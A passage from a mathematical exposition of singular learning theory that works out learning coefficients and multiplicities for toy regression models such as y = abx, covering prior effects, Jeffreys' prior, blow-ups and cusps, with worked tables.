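For comparison, take a regression on two inputs in which y has mean ax₁ + bx₂. Suppose that the inputs are uncorrelated, that each has mean square 1, and that the truth is again pure noise. Then

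K(a, b) = (a² + b²)/2,

and the only zero is the origin. With the same uniform prior, the region K ≤ ε is a disc of radius √(2ε), so V(ε) = πε/2 for ε up to 1/2. The integral of exp(−nK) is Gaussian and equals π/(2n), again up to an exponentially small error. Both formulas give λ = 1 and m = 1.

| Quantity | K = a²b²/2 | K = (a² + b²)/2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| V(ε) at ε = 0.005 | 0.330 | 0.00785 | 42 |
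| V(ε) at ε = 0.00005 | 0.0561 | 0.0000785 | 714 |
| V(ε) at ε = 0.0000005 | 0.00791 | 0.000000785 | 10,068 |
| Integral at n = 100 | 0.368 | 0.0157 | 23 |
| Integral at n = 10,000 | 0.0657 | 0.000157 | 418 |
| Integral at n = 1,000,000 | 0.00945 | 0.00000157 | 6,018 |

At ε = 0.005, nearly correct parameters hold a third of the prior probability in the product model, but less than 1% in the regular model. Each time ε is made a hundred times smaller, the regular model's volume shrinks by a factor of 100. The product model's volume shrinks by a factor of 5.9 the first time and 7.1 the second. A pure power with λ = 1/2 would shrink by a factor of 10 each time, but the logarithm in the product model's volume slows the decrease.

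The two halves of the table are closely related because parameters with K below about 1/n supply most of the integral, so I(n) should be near V(1/n). In the regular model the two are equal, apart from the exponentially small error. In the product model, V(1/10,000) is 0.0744 and I(10,000) is 0.0657, so I(n)/V(1/n) is 0.883. The general formulas for the leading terms imply that this ratio tends to Γ(λ + 1), which is 1 for λ = 1 and 0.886 for λ = 1/2.

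### Other powers of a and b

Nothing in the calculation depends on a and b having the same exponent. Let the mean of y be a^p b^q x, where p and q are positive integers, and keep the truth at zero. The slope c is now a^p b^q, so K = a^(2p)b^(2q)/2 and k = (p, q). Every h_j is still zero, so λ depends only on the larger exponent:

λ = 1/(2 max(p, q)),

with m = 2 if p = q and m = 1 otherwise. The zeta function is 2^(−z)/((2pz + 1)(2qz + 1)), which has a double pole only when p and q are equal.

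The volume is again an elementary function of t = √(2ε). If p and q differ,

V(ε) = (q t^(1/q) − p t^(1/p))/(q − p),

and if they are equal, V(ε) = t^(1/p)(1 + (1/p) log(1/t)). For small t, the larger of the two exponents dominates the first formula.

| Mean of y | λ | m | V at ε = 0.005 | V at ε = 0.00005 | V at ε = 0.0000005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| abx | 1/2 | 2 | 0.330 | 0.0561 | 0.00791 |
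| ab²x | 1/4 | 1 | 0.532 | 0.190 | 0.0622 |
| a²b²x | 1/4 | 2 | 0.680 | 0.330 | 0.141 |

Squaring b halves λ to 1/4, because b² is small for many more values of b than b is. Squaring a as well leaves λ at 1/4, but a and b tie again, so the logarithm returns. Apart from a constant factor, the loss for ab²x is w₁²w₂⁴, with a as w₁ and b as w₂. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) uses this loss to illustrate the learning coefficient, drawing it below the regular loss w₁² + w₂², which has λ = 1.

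### A route through exercises

Readers who want to work up to the product model by hand can use the exercises in Furman (2024), *Singular learning theory*, on the forum LessWrong. Problem 5 covers the product. It has no input x, and y is normal with variance 1 and mean a^p b^q. K is still the same function as above, because it depended on x only through the mean square of x, which was 1.

The set begins with a normal distribution whose mean μ is the only parameter. When the true mean is 0, K = μ²/2 and λ = 1/2. Problem 2 replaces the mean with μ³. This model contains the same distributions, but K is μ⁶/2 and λ falls to 1/6. If the true mean is not 0, λ is 1/2 again. Problem 3 is to plot both versions.

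In problem 4 the mean is a + b, which is the mildest form of redundancy. With a true mean of 0, K = (a + b)²/2. The distribution depends only on a + b, so one can discard the direction along which a + b is constant and apply the regular formula with d = 1, which gives λ = 1/2. With the uniform prior on the square, the volume is exactly t − t²/4, so there is no logarithm. Furman then asks why this shortcut fails for singular models in general.

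Problem 5 shows how counting one parameter as redundant can fail. For the mean ab, this shortcut gives an exponent of 1/2, which happens to be right, but it misses the logarithmic factor in the volume. At ε = 0.005, the volume is 0.330 for the product ab and 0.0975 for the sum a + b, which has no such factor. For the mean ab², the shortcut still gives 1/2, but λ is 1/4.

The Fisher information matrix has rank at most 1, because its entries are products of the derivatives of the mean with respect to a and b. The model is therefore singular at every parameter. For the mean ab, the derivatives are b and a, so the rank is 0 only at the origin. For ab², they are b² and 2ab, so the rank is 0 wherever b = 0. If p and q are both at least 2, the rank is 0 on both axes. At the origin, the matrix is zero for every choice of p and q, so it does not determine whether λ is 1/2, 1/4 or 1/6.

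A later problem in the set has readers repeat the first calculation with a different prior, to see that λ stays the same. One can do this for the product too. Give a and b independent standard normal priors. Averaging exp(−na²b²/2) over a gives (1 + nb²)^(−1/2), and averaging that over b gives, for large n,

(log n + 3 log 2 − γ)/√(2πn).

At n = 10,000 this is 0.0427, compared with 0.0657 for the uniform prior. The powers of n and log n are the same, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2 as before. The coefficient of n^(−1/2) log n drops from 0.627 to 0.399, in proportion to the prior density at the origin, which drops from 1/4 to 1/(2π). The density elsewhere on the axes affects only the constant added to log n, because the double pole comes only from the point where a and b are both zero.

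## Why one half and not one: what does the singularity change?

The product model has λ = 1/2, while a regular model with the same number of parameters has λ = 1. The two lines of correct parameters cross at the origin, but λ would be 1/2 even without this crossing. The slogan that singularities lower complexity, often used to explain such gaps, is therefore misleading here because it suggests that the origin, the most singular-looking parameter, is responsible.

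λ is lower because a and b can change together without changing their product, whatever the true slope is. The crossing exists only when the true slope is 0, and it adds a logarithm to the volume but does not change the exponent. Graziani found something similar in networks with polynomial activation functions. There, λ can keep its usual value at a singular point of the set of functions that a network can compute, even though one would expect it to drop.

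### The redundant direction

Suppose that the true slope is c₀, somewhere between −1 and 1 but not 0. Then

K(a, b) = (ab − c₀)²/2,

and the zero set is the hyperbola ab = c₀. It has two smooth branches that never meet. Multiplying a by some number and dividing b by the same number moves a parameter along its branch and leaves the model's distribution as it was.

K is not a product of powers of a and b any more, but one change of variables fixes that. Keep a, and replace b with

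u = ab − c₀.

Suzuki and colleagues use the same coordinate in their test-answer model. It works because a is never 0 on the hyperbola, so one can recover b as (u + c₀)/a. The area element da db becomes da du/|a|, and 1/|a| is a smooth positive factor near the curve. In the new coordinates K = u²/2, so the exponents are k = (0, 1) and h = (0, 0). Only u supplies a candidate, and

λ = 1/2, m = 1.

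(The hyperbola leaves the square through its edges, where part of each neighbourhood is missing. Missing volume cannot lower λ.)

One can also take logarithms, as Drton and colleagues suggest for equations between products and non-zero constants. In each quadrant, ab = c₀ becomes log|a| + log|b| = log|c₀|, one linear equation in two unknowns. This equation removes one dimension, and each dimension removed this way adds 1/2 to λ. Graziani proves a general version. Let k be the dimension of the set of functions the model can represent. If the derivative of the map from parameters to functions has rank k at every correct parameter, then λ = k/2 and m = 1, however many parameters there are. The functions cx form a line, so k = 1.

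The factor of two comes from the shape of the region K ≤ ε. In the regular model with mean ax₁ + bx₂, the region is a disc. Both of its dimensions shrink like √ε, so its area is proportional to ε. For the product, the region is a band around the hyperbola. Its width shrinks like √ε but its length hardly changes, so its area is proportional to √ε. The regression y = cx also has λ = 1/2, so splitting the slope into two factors does not change the exponent.

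### What happens where the axes cross

As c₀ approaches 0, the hyperbola approaches the two axes. In the calculation for a true slope of 0, the local learning coefficient was 1/2 everywhere on the axes, including the origin. The crossing there changes only the multiplicity, which rises to 2.

The same holds for any K in normal crossing form with every h_j equal to 0. At a point where several of the surfaces w_j = 0 meet, we can number the coordinates so that w_1 has the largest exponent, and the rule gives λ = 1/(2k_1). The surface w_1 = 0 contains points arbitrarily close to this crossing at which none of the other coordinates is 0. Near such a point, the other factors of K are positive, so K equals w_1^(2k_1) times a positive factor. The zero set there is just the smooth surface w_1 = 0, and λ is again 1/(2k_1). A crossing can raise m, but its λ is therefore never below the smallest λ at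 nearby smooth points.

The learning coefficient λ at a crossing can be smaller than at some of the other true parameters nearby. With mean ab²x and a true slope of 0, λ is 1/2 along the line a = 0 away from the origin, and 1/4 along the line b = 0, including the origin. The lower value comes from the square on b, which gives 1/4 along the whole line b = 0, so comparing the origin only with the line a = 0 would wrongly suggest that the crossing halves λ.

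Graziani gives a network version of this, with one input, one hidden neuron and one output. The activation raises its input to the power r, so the network computes b(ax)^r. For r ≥ 2, λ is 1/(2r) if the true function is zero and 1/2 otherwise. The functions the network can compute form a straight line, which has no singular points, so the drop from 1/2 to 1/(2r) comes entirely from how the parameters map onto that line.

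The proof applies only when K is a product in the original parameters. Some other zero sets have singular points that do lower λ. For K = (a² − b³)², for instance, λ is 5/12 at the cusp and 1/2 on the rest of the curve.

In the product model, any smooth point of the zero set gives the exact λ, though not the exact m. This helps with calculation because smooth points are easier to handle and make up most of the zero set. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (Kurumadani, 2024) gives a formula for λ at many smooth points and uses it as an upper bound on the global value. For neural networks with one hidden layer, that bound is sometimes far from the known value, so *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives bounds at singular points.

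Raising m does change where the nearly correct parameters lie. The small square around the origin with a and b both between −0.1 and 0.1 holds 1% of the prior probability. For t no larger than 0.01, the parameters whose slope is within t of 0 have total prior probability t(1 + log(1/t)), of which 2t log 10, or about 4.6t, lies outside the square. The outside part is proportional to t, so the log(1/t) term in the total comes from inside the square.

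| Slopes within t of zero | Share inside the small square |
|---|---|
| t = 10^(−2) | 18% |
| t = 10^(−4) | 55% |
| t = 10^(−8) | 76% |
| t = 10^(−16) | 88% |

The share near the origin tends to 100%, but very slowly. If the origin had a smaller λ than the rest of the axes, the share outside would shrink faster, as a power of t. The concentration concerns only the pair (a, b), and nobody could detect it from the model's predictions, because every point on the axes gives the same distribution for y.

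### Where the logarithm comes from

The likelihood depends on a and b only through the slope c = ab, so for any question about data, the product model is equivalent to the one-parameter regression y = cx with an unusual prior on c.

To find that prior, fix a first. If b is uniform between −1 and 1, then c is uniform between −|a| and |a|, with density 1/(2|a|). A given slope c is possible only if |a| is at least |c|. Averaging over a, which has density 1/2 on each side of zero, gives

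p(c) = ½ ∫ da/a from |c| to 1 = −½ log|c|.

The density goes to infinity at c = 0, although the total probability is 1. Integrating it from −t to t gives t(1 − log t), the same volume as before. Around a nonzero true slope c₀, the density is finite, and for small t the volume is approximately 2t·p(c₀) = t log(1/|c₀|). That logarithm doesn't depend on ε, so m = 1.

A uniform prior on c has density 1/2 between −1 and 1. The product model's density equals this at |c| = 1/e, about 0.368, and is higher for slopes closer to zero and lower for slopes farther from it.

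| Slopes | Prior probability, c = ab | Prior probability, uniform c |
|---|---|---|
| Within 0.01 of zero | 5.6% | 1% |
| Within 1/e of zero | 73.6% | 36.8% |
| Further than 0.9 from zero | 0.5% | 10% |

Steep slopes are rare because a and b both have to be close to 1 or −1.

These differences carry over to the integral of exp(−nK). For a fixed true slope c₀ other than 0 and large n, the integral for the product model is log(1/|c₀|) times the integral for y = cx with a uniform prior. This ratio is 0.69 at a true slope of 0.5 and 0.11 at 0.9. At a true slope of exactly 0, the ratio is ½(log n + γ + log 2), with γ ≈ 0.577 as before, which is 5.2 at n = 10,000 and keeps growing. A true slope close to 0 behaves like 0 until n is large enough for the data to distinguish the two. The integral is therefore larger for the product model than for y = cx when the true slope is small, and smaller when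 the true slope is large. Neither difference affects λ.

The density of slopes is high at zero because ab changes slowly near the origin. At the point (a, b), the product ab changes at a rate of √(a² + b²) in its steepest direction, so the parameters with slopes between c and c + dc form a band of width dc/√(a² + b²). This band is wider nearer the origin. Hyperbolas with smaller c pass closer to the origin, so their bands cover more area.

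The logarithm disappears when the crossing is removed. If a is instead uniform between 0.5 and 1, with b as before, the zero set is the segment b = 0, and the density of c at zero is log 2, about 0.69. The learning coefficient is still 1/2, but m is 1.

Changing the prior without cutting out the crossing usually leaves the logarithm in place. For any prior φ that is continuous and positive at the origin, the density of c near zero is approximately 2φ(0, 0) log(1/|c|). For standard normal a and b this is log(1/|c|)/π. One can still cancel the logarithm by force. The prior density

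1/(4 log(1/|ab|))

on the square makes c exactly uniform. But it is 0 on both axes, so it gives no density to precisely the parameters that are correct when the true slope is 0.

### The Fisher matrix at the origin

For the mean abx and inputs with mean square 1, the Fisher information matrix has the rows

(b², ab) and (ab, a²).

The matrix sends the vector (a, −b) to zero. This vector points along the hyperbola through the point (a, b), the direction in which a grows and b shrinks by the same proportion. The matrix multiplies the perpendicular vector (b, a) by a² + b². It therefore has rank 1, except at the origin, where it is zero.

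| Model and correct parameter | Rank | Half the rank | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = cx, the true slope | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| y = abx, on the hyperbola ab = c₀ | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| y = abx, on an axis but not at the origin | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| y = abx, at the origin | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 2 |

Half the rank gives the correct learning coefficient in three rows but fails at the origin, where it gives 0. For the coefficient to be 0, K would have to be zero on some fixed share of the prior, but K is zero only on the axes, which have no area.

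In *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks*, Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) use the half-rank formula, assuming that the quadratic approximation to K is exact. They infer from the formula that learning favours critical points, the parameters where the derivative of the parameter-to-function map has less than its usual rank. This argument needs the assumption to hold at critical points. The product model's only critical point is the origin, where the quadratic approximation is the constant zero but K is not, so the assumption fails there.

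In the integral of exp(−nK), the weight of a neighbourhood of the origin relative to one elsewhere on the axes grows like log n, whereas the half-rank formula predicts √n. At n = 10,000, ignoring constants, that is a factor of about 9 instead of 100. This model does have a bias towards the critical point, but it is much weaker than the half-rank formula predicts.

The main theorem of Kohn and colleagues does not rest on this formula. It states that, for activations of high enough degree, the critical points are exactly the parameters at which some hidden neuron is inactive or duplicates another. (The smallest networks need an exception. In b(ax)^r, setting b = 0 with a ≠ 0 makes the only neuron inactive, but the derivative with respect to b is still a^r x^r, so the rank stays at 1.)

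A more careful use of the rank does give the right number. In a model with d parameters and a Fisher matrix of rank r, the local learning coefficient is at most (d + r)/4. The r directions with nonzero Fisher information contribute 1/2 each. In the other d − r directions, K grows no faster than a fourth power, so each contributes at most 1/4. At the origin of the product model, d = 2 and r = 0, so the bound is 1/2, which is the exact value. Suzuki and colleagues add a correction to the rank for each such product, which also gives 1/2.

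Graziani sharpens the bound by subtracting the dimension of the network's symmetries from d. The product model has one symmetry, the rescaling that multiplies a and divides b by the same number. Subtracting it at the origin would give a bound of 1/4, which is false. The theorem covers only parameters where the symmetries act freely, meaning that every nontrivial rescaling moves the parameter. Every rescaling leaves the origin fixed, so nothing can be subtracted there and both a and b count toward d.

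Half the rank can also give the wrong λ where the zero set is smooth. Kurumadani mixes two binomial distributions, each counting successes in two trials, with unknown success probabilities and an unknown mixing weight. If both true probabilities are 1/2, the weight makes no difference, and the zero set near the equal mixture is a straight line. After a change of coordinates, K is comparable to θ₁² + θ₂⁴, so λ = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. The rank is 1, so half the rank is 1/2, while half the number of directions that leave the line is 1.

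### The sum y = (a + b)x

The model with mean (a + b)x is redundant, like the product, but its redundancy causes no trouble. As before, one can discard the direction along which s = a + b is constant and keep a regular model with the single parameter s. This works for every true slope inside the allowed range, including 0, because every entry of the Fisher matrix is 1, so its rank never drops.

With a and b uniform on the square, the sum s = a + b has the triangular density (2 − |s|)/4 between −2 and 2. It peaks at s = 0 with the value 1/2, the same as the constant density of a uniform prior on c between −1 and 1. The sum also makes small slopes more likely than large ones, but its density stays finite and has no logarithm.

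The product looks like the sum when a and b are both nonzero, because log|a| and log|b| then add up to log|c|. The logarithms are undefined at zero, and no other smooth coordinates make the product look like the sum near the origin. If smooth coordinates s and v made ab depend on s alone there, the zero set of ab would consist of curves of constant s, which never cross. But the zero set consists of the two axes, which cross at the origin. A smooth change of coordinates can remove the redundant direction near every parameter of the product model except the origin.

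### What "one effective parameter" means

Suzuki and colleagues say one may view λ as half the effective number of parameters. *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (2024) also treats 2λ as an indicator of complexity, equal to d in a regular model and at most d in a singular one. For the product model, 2λ = 1 whether or not the true slope is 0.

The learning coefficient λ describes how the complexity penalty grows with the number of observations n. When n increases tenfold, the penalty's leading term, λ log n, rises by half of log 10, about 1.15, for both y = abx and y = cx. For a regular model with two parameters, it rises by log 10, about 2.3.

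It would be a mistake to conclude that one of the two parameters is working and the other is idle. On the axis b = 0, away from the origin, b affects the slope to first order and a does not. On the axis a = 0 the roles are reversed. At the origin neither parameter has any effect to first order. *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* suggests counting a parameter as 1/p if the first derivatives that do not vanish are of order p. Second derivatives are the first to survive at the origin, so a and b count as half a parameter each. (The paper's exact formula comes with a condition that the product breaks along the axes, but the total is still right.)

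The value 2λ = 1 also does not determine the size of the penalty at a given n. With 1,000 observations, minus the logarithm of the integral of exp(−nK) is as follows:

| Model and true slope | 2λ | m | Penalty at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = ax₁ + bx₂, both slopes 0 | 2 | 1 | 6.46 |
| y = abx, slope 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 3.59 |
| y = cx, slope 0 or 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 3.23 |
| y = abx, slope 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.82 |

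The last three rows have the same λ, but the penalty for the product is almost twice as large at slope 0.5 as at slope 0. The difference comes from the prior that a and b induce on the slope, whose density is modest at 0.5 and infinite at 0.

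## Where do the exponents h_j come from?

In the product model with a uniform prior, both h_j are 0, and λ depends only on the powers in K. An h_j above 0 means that values of w_j near 0 are rarer than under a uniform density, which raises the candidate (h_j+1)/(2k_j). The exponent h_j can be positive because the prior is zero where w_j = 0, or because K needs a change of variables whose volume factor (the absolute value of its Jacobian determinant) is zero there. When both happen, the exponents add, because the density in the new coordinates is the prior times the volume factor.

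### Priors that vanish on an axis

For y = abx with a true slope of 0, K = a²b²/2 and k = (1, 1). If the prior on the square is proportional to |a|² instead of uniform, then h = (2, 0), and the candidates for the learning coefficient are 3/2 from a and 1/2 from b. The learning coefficient is still 1/2, but now only b gives that value, so the multiplicity m drops from 2 to 1.

A prior proportional to |ab| has more effect. It gives h = (1, 1), which raises both candidates to 1, so λ = 1 with m = 2. With t = √(2ε), the same integral as before gives volumes of (3t − t³)/2 for the first prior and t²(1 + 2 log(1/t)) for the second.

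| Prior density on the square | λ | m | V at ε = 0.005 | V at ε = 0.00005 | V at ε = 0.0000005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 | 0.330 | 0.0561 | 0.00791 |
| 3a²/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.150 | 0.0150 | 0.00150 |
| abs(ab) | 1 | 2 | 0.0561 | 0.00102 | 0.0000148 |

With the last prior, λ equals the value for a regular model with two parameters, but the model is still singular. The prior density of the slope c = ab is now 2|c| log(1/|c|), which is zero at c = 0. This prior gives slopes near 0 very little probability, which makes λ larger when the true slope is 0. If the true slope were 0.5, λ would be 1/2 as usual.

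A prior can also vanish only at the origin. The density 3(a²+b²)/8 does, and by symmetry it gives exactly the same volume as 3a²/4, so m = 1 here too. The logarithm came from the region near the origin, and this prior has too little probability there to produce one.

### Does the prior matter or not?

Papers often say that λ does not depend on the prior, and the careful ones attach a condition. *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (2025) assumes a prior that is smooth and positive everywhere, and states that its precise form then has no further effect on the learning coefficients. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) requires only that the prior be positive on the zero set. The priors 3a²/4 and |ab| both violate that condition, so they do not contradict the claim.

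The prior leaves λ unchanged if it is positive at even one point where the local learning coefficient takes its smallest value, so it need not be positive on the whole zero set. A positive prior doesn't change the local coefficient at that point, and wherever the prior vanishes it can only raise the local coefficient. The density 3a²/4 is positive on the line b = 0 away from the origin, so λ stays at 1/2. The density |ab| is zero on both axes, so no point on them meets this condition.

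Positive factors drop out of vanishing priors too, so only the location and speed of the prior's vanishing matter. Lin proves this for priors that are a positive smooth function times the absolute value of an analytic one. This excludes the density 1/(4 log(1/|ab|)), which made the slope exactly uniform. That density goes to zero at the axes more slowly than any power, so no h_j describes it. With that prior, λ is still 1/2, and m is 1.

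### Jeffreys' prior

The well-known Jeffreys' prior vanishes at singular parameters because its density is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, which is zero there. Its appeal is that two people who describe the same regular family with different parameters get the same prior on the distributions.

The regression y = μ³x shows what this does to λ. When the true slope is 0, K = μ⁶/2, and a uniform prior on μ gives λ = 1/6. The mean has derivative 3μ²x, so the Fisher information is 9μ⁴ and Jeffreys' prior is proportional to μ². With k = 3 and h = 2,

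λ = (2 + 1)/6 = 1/2.

This must match the value for y = cx, because the two models differ only by the substitution c = μ³. Jeffreys' prior for c is uniform, and since dc = 3μ² dμ, a uniform prior on c is a prior proportional to μ² on μ. More generally, if the mean is μ^p x, then k = p and h = p − 1, so (h + 1)/(2k) = p/(2p) = 1/2 for any power p.

Watanabe proved in *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities* that if some parameter in the interior of the parameter space gives the true distribution, then under Jeffreys' prior either λ > d/2, or λ = d/2 and m = 1. Positive priors, by contrast, give λ ≤ d/2. For neural networks with one hidden layer, Watanabe finds that λ = d/2 and m = 1 under Jeffreys' prior, even when the Fisher matrix is not invertible at the true parameter.

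It is not obvious how λ could exceed d/2, but a small example does it. Let the mean of y be ax₁ + a²bx₂, where a and b lie between −1 and 1, the inputs are uncorrelated with mean square 1, and the truth is pure noise. Then

K = a²(1 + a²b²)/2,

and Jeffreys' prior is proportional to a². So k = 1 and h = 2 for a, and λ = 3/2, although d/2 = 1. The slopes this model can produce, c₁ = a and c₂ = a²b, satisfy |c₂| ≤ c₁². That region narrows to a point at the truth, and Jeffreys' prior is uniform over it, so very little probability lies close by. (A uniform prior on a and b would give 1/2.)

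Watanabe recommends Jeffreys' prior for choosing between models but not for prediction. In a network, the Fisher determinant is zero exactly at the parameters that represent a smaller network. Jeffreys' prior has zero density at those parameters, so it restores the full BIC penalty for units that aren't needed to represent the true distribution. A prior that is positive there keeps λ small, which keeps the average prediction error small.

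None of this helps with y = abx, because its Fisher matrix never has rank 2. The determinant is therefore zero at every parameter, and its square root cannot be normalised into a prior. One can define Jeffreys' prior for the slope c, but not for the pair (a, b).

### The regular model as a special case

The other source of the h_j is easiest to see in a regular model. Take

K = (w₁² + w₂²)/2

with a uniform prior on the square. This is a sum, so the rule does not apply to it directly. Put w₁ = u and w₂ = uv. Then

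K = u²(1 + v²)/2,

and 1 + v² is a positive factor, so K is now in normal crossing form with k = (1, 0). The area element dw₁ dw₂ becomes |u| du dv, which gives h = (1, 0). Only u supplies a candidate:

λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, m = 1.

Without the volume factor, the answer would have been 1/2. The coordinate v is the slope of the line from the origin to the point (w₁, w₂), and u is the position along that line, so every pair (0, v) stands for the origin. In the (u, v) plane, K vanishes along the whole line u = 0, but a strip around that line covers only a small area in the original plane. The factor |u| accounts for this difference in area.

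Geometers call this change of variables a blow-up because it replaces one point with the set of all directions through it. Ganev's *Notes on Flatness and the Real Log Canonical Threshold* defines the blown-up plane as the set of pairs (p, ℓ), where p is a point and ℓ is a line through the origin that contains p. No single pair of coordinates covers the blown-up plane. The chart above misses the vertical direction, so we also need the chart w₁ = uv, w₂ = u, which again gives λ = 1 by symmetry.

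The charts also reproduce the volume. In the first chart, restricted to |v| ≤ 1, K ≤ ε means u² ≤ 2ε/(1 + v²). Integrating |u|/4 over u gives ε/(2(1 + v²)), and integrating that over v from −1 to 1 gives πε/4. The other chart contributes the same amount, so the total is πε/2, as before.

In d dimensions, put w₁ = u and w_j = uv_j for the rest. The sum of squares becomes u² times a positive factor, and the volume factor is |u|^(d−1). So k = 1, h = d − 1 and

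λ = ((d − 1) + 1)/2 = d/2.

The same rule therefore gives the regular value. Graziani derives it using polar coordinates, where the volume element contains the radius to the power d − 1.

The product model's K does not need a blow-up, but applying one gives the same λ and m. Setting a = u and b = uv turns K into u⁴v²/2, with volume factor |u|. The candidates are 2/4 for u and 1/2 for v, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Ganev explains why this holds in general. Blowing up a product of powers gives u the sum of the old exponents, and h + 1 is the number of coordinates involved, so the candidate for u is one over the average of the old exponents. That average is never larger than the largest exponent, so the new candidate is never below the old minimum.

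Watanabe's calculation for networks combines exponents from the prior and the volume factor. In a network with M inputs, H hidden units and N outputs, each hidden unit has M incoming weights, a bias and N outgoing weights, so d = H(M + N + 1). Let the true function be 0, and blow up the HN outgoing weights together, with u as the common factor. Then K is u² times another function, and the volume factor contributes HN − 1 to h. The network's derivative with respect to each of the H(M + 1) incoming weights and biases contains a factor u, so Jeffreys' prior contributes another H(M + 1). The total is h = d − 1, which makes d/2 a candidate for λ. One candidate gives only an upper bound on λ, but λ is at least d/2 by the general theorem, so λ = d/2.

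### Hironaka's theorem

The blow-up of the sum of squares took one step. Hironaka's theorem guarantees that some change of variables works for every analytic K that is not constant. Near any zero of K, there is a space of the same dimension and an analytic map from it onto a neighbourhood of that zero, with these properties:

- Away from the zero set of K, the map is one-to-one and has an analytic inverse.
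- Around each point of the new space there are coordinates in which K is a positive factor times a product of even powers, and the volume factor is a positive factor times a product of powers.
- Finitely many such charts are enough to cover everything that maps to a small closed neighbourhood of the zero.

The k_j and h_j can differ from chart to chart, so each chart has its own candidates for λ. The local λ is the smallest candidate over all charts, because the zeta function is a finite sum of integrals, one per chart, whose largest poles cannot cancel. The multiplicity is the largest number of coordinates that attain this minimum at a single point.

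Different resolutions of the same function produce different exponents. Kosta and Windisch note that the minimum is always the same, because it is a pole of a zeta function defined without charts.

Finding the map is much harder than knowing that it exists. Watanabe points out that an incomplete resolution is still useful, since any chart already in normal crossing form gives an upper bound on λ. In 2010, Lin knew of no program that computed real log canonical thresholds. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives the first exact algorithm that handles every polynomial in two variables with rational coefficients. The algorithm makes a series of substitutions that shift one variable by a power of the other, then computes the local λ at the origin from the exponents in the resulting polynomial.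 If the original polynomial has degree p in x and q in y, this takes fewer than (q + ½)p rounds.

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues also explain how to get the global λ from its local values. They factor K into powers of polynomials that have no repeated factors. At a smooth point of the zero set, the local λ is 1/s, where s is the power of the factor that vanishes there. This leaves only finitely many points to check. For K = a²b²/2, s is 2, so the local λ is 1/2 at every smooth point, and only the origin is left to check.

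### Three lines through a point

Let the mean of y be ab(a + b)x, with a true slope of 0. Ignoring the constant 1/2,

K = (ab(a + b))².

The zero set consists of three lines through the origin. Away from the origin, K is the square of one coordinate times a positive factor, so λ = 1/2. At the origin, K is not in normal crossing form, because two coordinates can supply only two lines. The substitution a = u, b = uv gives

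K = u⁶v²(1 + v)²,

with volume factor |u|. The candidate for u is (1 + 1)/6 = 1/3. The lines b = 0 and a + b = 0 have become v = 0 and v = −1, which are now separate and each give 1/2. The line a = 0 shows up in the other chart, also with 1/2. So λ = 1/3 and m = 1.

Here a singular point lowers the learning coefficient, unlike the crossing in y = abx. The same calculation for n lines gives K a factor u^(2n), so the candidate for u is 2/(2n) = 1/n, while each line still gives 1/2. With two lines, the candidates are equal, so the crossing only raises m to 2. With three or more lines, 1/n is less than 1/2, so the crossing determines the learning coefficient, in agreement with the formula of Kosta and Windisch.

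One can see the reason without any charts. Near the origin K has degree 2n, so a disc of radius about ε^(1/(2n)) fits inside the region K ≤ ε. Its area is of order ε^(1/n). The strips along the lines have area of order ε^(1/2). For three lines and a uniform prior on the square, the two contributions show up as separate terms:

V(ε) ≈ 3.97 ε^(1/3) − 3 ε^(1/2).

At ε = 10^(−6) this is about 0.037. (The second term is negative because the first one counts the strips as if they continued beyond the edges of the square.)

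Kosta and Windisch also let the lines have different powers, with line i appearing in the mean to the power s_i. The candidate for u is 1/(s₁ + ... + s_n), and line i gives 1/(2s_i). The crossing lowers λ only if the largest power is smaller than the sum of the others. This is impossible with two lines, so no mean of the form a^p b^q x has a smaller λ at the origin than on both axes.

### The cusp

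Two branches or more are not necessary for a drop. The curve a² = b³ has a single sharp point at the origin, called a cusp, and K = (a² − b³)² vanishes on it. Ganev resolves the same curve, up to a change of sign, with three blow-ups. In one of the resulting charts they combine into a = u³v², b = u²v, which gives

K = u¹²v⁶(v − 1)²,

with volume factor u⁴v². The candidates are 5/12 for u, 3/6 = 1/2 for v, and 1/2 for v − 1. The last of these belongs to the smooth part of the curve. The remaining charts give nothing below 5/12, so λ = 5/12 and m = 1 at the cusp.

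A scaling argument gives λ = 5/12 more quickly. If a is of size s³ and b is of size s², then a² and b³ are both of size s⁶, and K is of size s¹². These parameters fill a box with area of order s⁵, which is ε^(5/12) when ε = s¹². Sharper cusps lower λ further. Ganev's general formula gives λ = (1/p + 1/q)/2 at the origin for K = (a^p − b^q)² when p and q have no common factor and both exceed 1, so λ = 7/20 for the cusp a² = b⁵.

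Graziani also reports that cusps lower λ, but there the word refers to the set of functions that a network can compute, not to the zero set. A function is a cusp if, at one of the parameters that produce it, the derivative of the parameter-to-function map has less than its usual rank. It is a node if separate families of parameters produce it. In the interior of the parameter space, and where the network's symmetries act freely, cusps lower λ, but a function that is only a node does not change it. This is because λ is a minimum over single parameters. The branches of a node meet only in the space of functions, so the derivative still has its usual rank at each parameter that produces the node.

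### Boundaries

So far the zeros of interest have been inside the parameter space. If a zero lies on the boundary, the parameter space contains only part of its neighbourhood, which can raise the local λ. In Lin's wedge, for example, xy² has a threshold of 2/3 instead of 1/2.

A blow-up explains that value. Let the mean be ab²x with a true slope of 0, and require 0 ≤ a ≤ b. Put b = u and a = uv. The wedge becomes a box, with v between 0 and 1, so the rule applies:

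K = u⁶v²/2, with volume factor u.

The candidates are 1/3 for u and 1/2 for v, so λ = 1/3, compared with 1/4 without the constraint. In the product model, the same constraint leaves λ at 1/2 and m at 2, because K is u⁴v²/2 and both candidates are 1/2. Narrowing the wedge to b/2 ≤ a ≤ 2b keeps v away from 0, which removes its candidate and lowers m to 1, but λ stays at 1/2 because u still gives that value.

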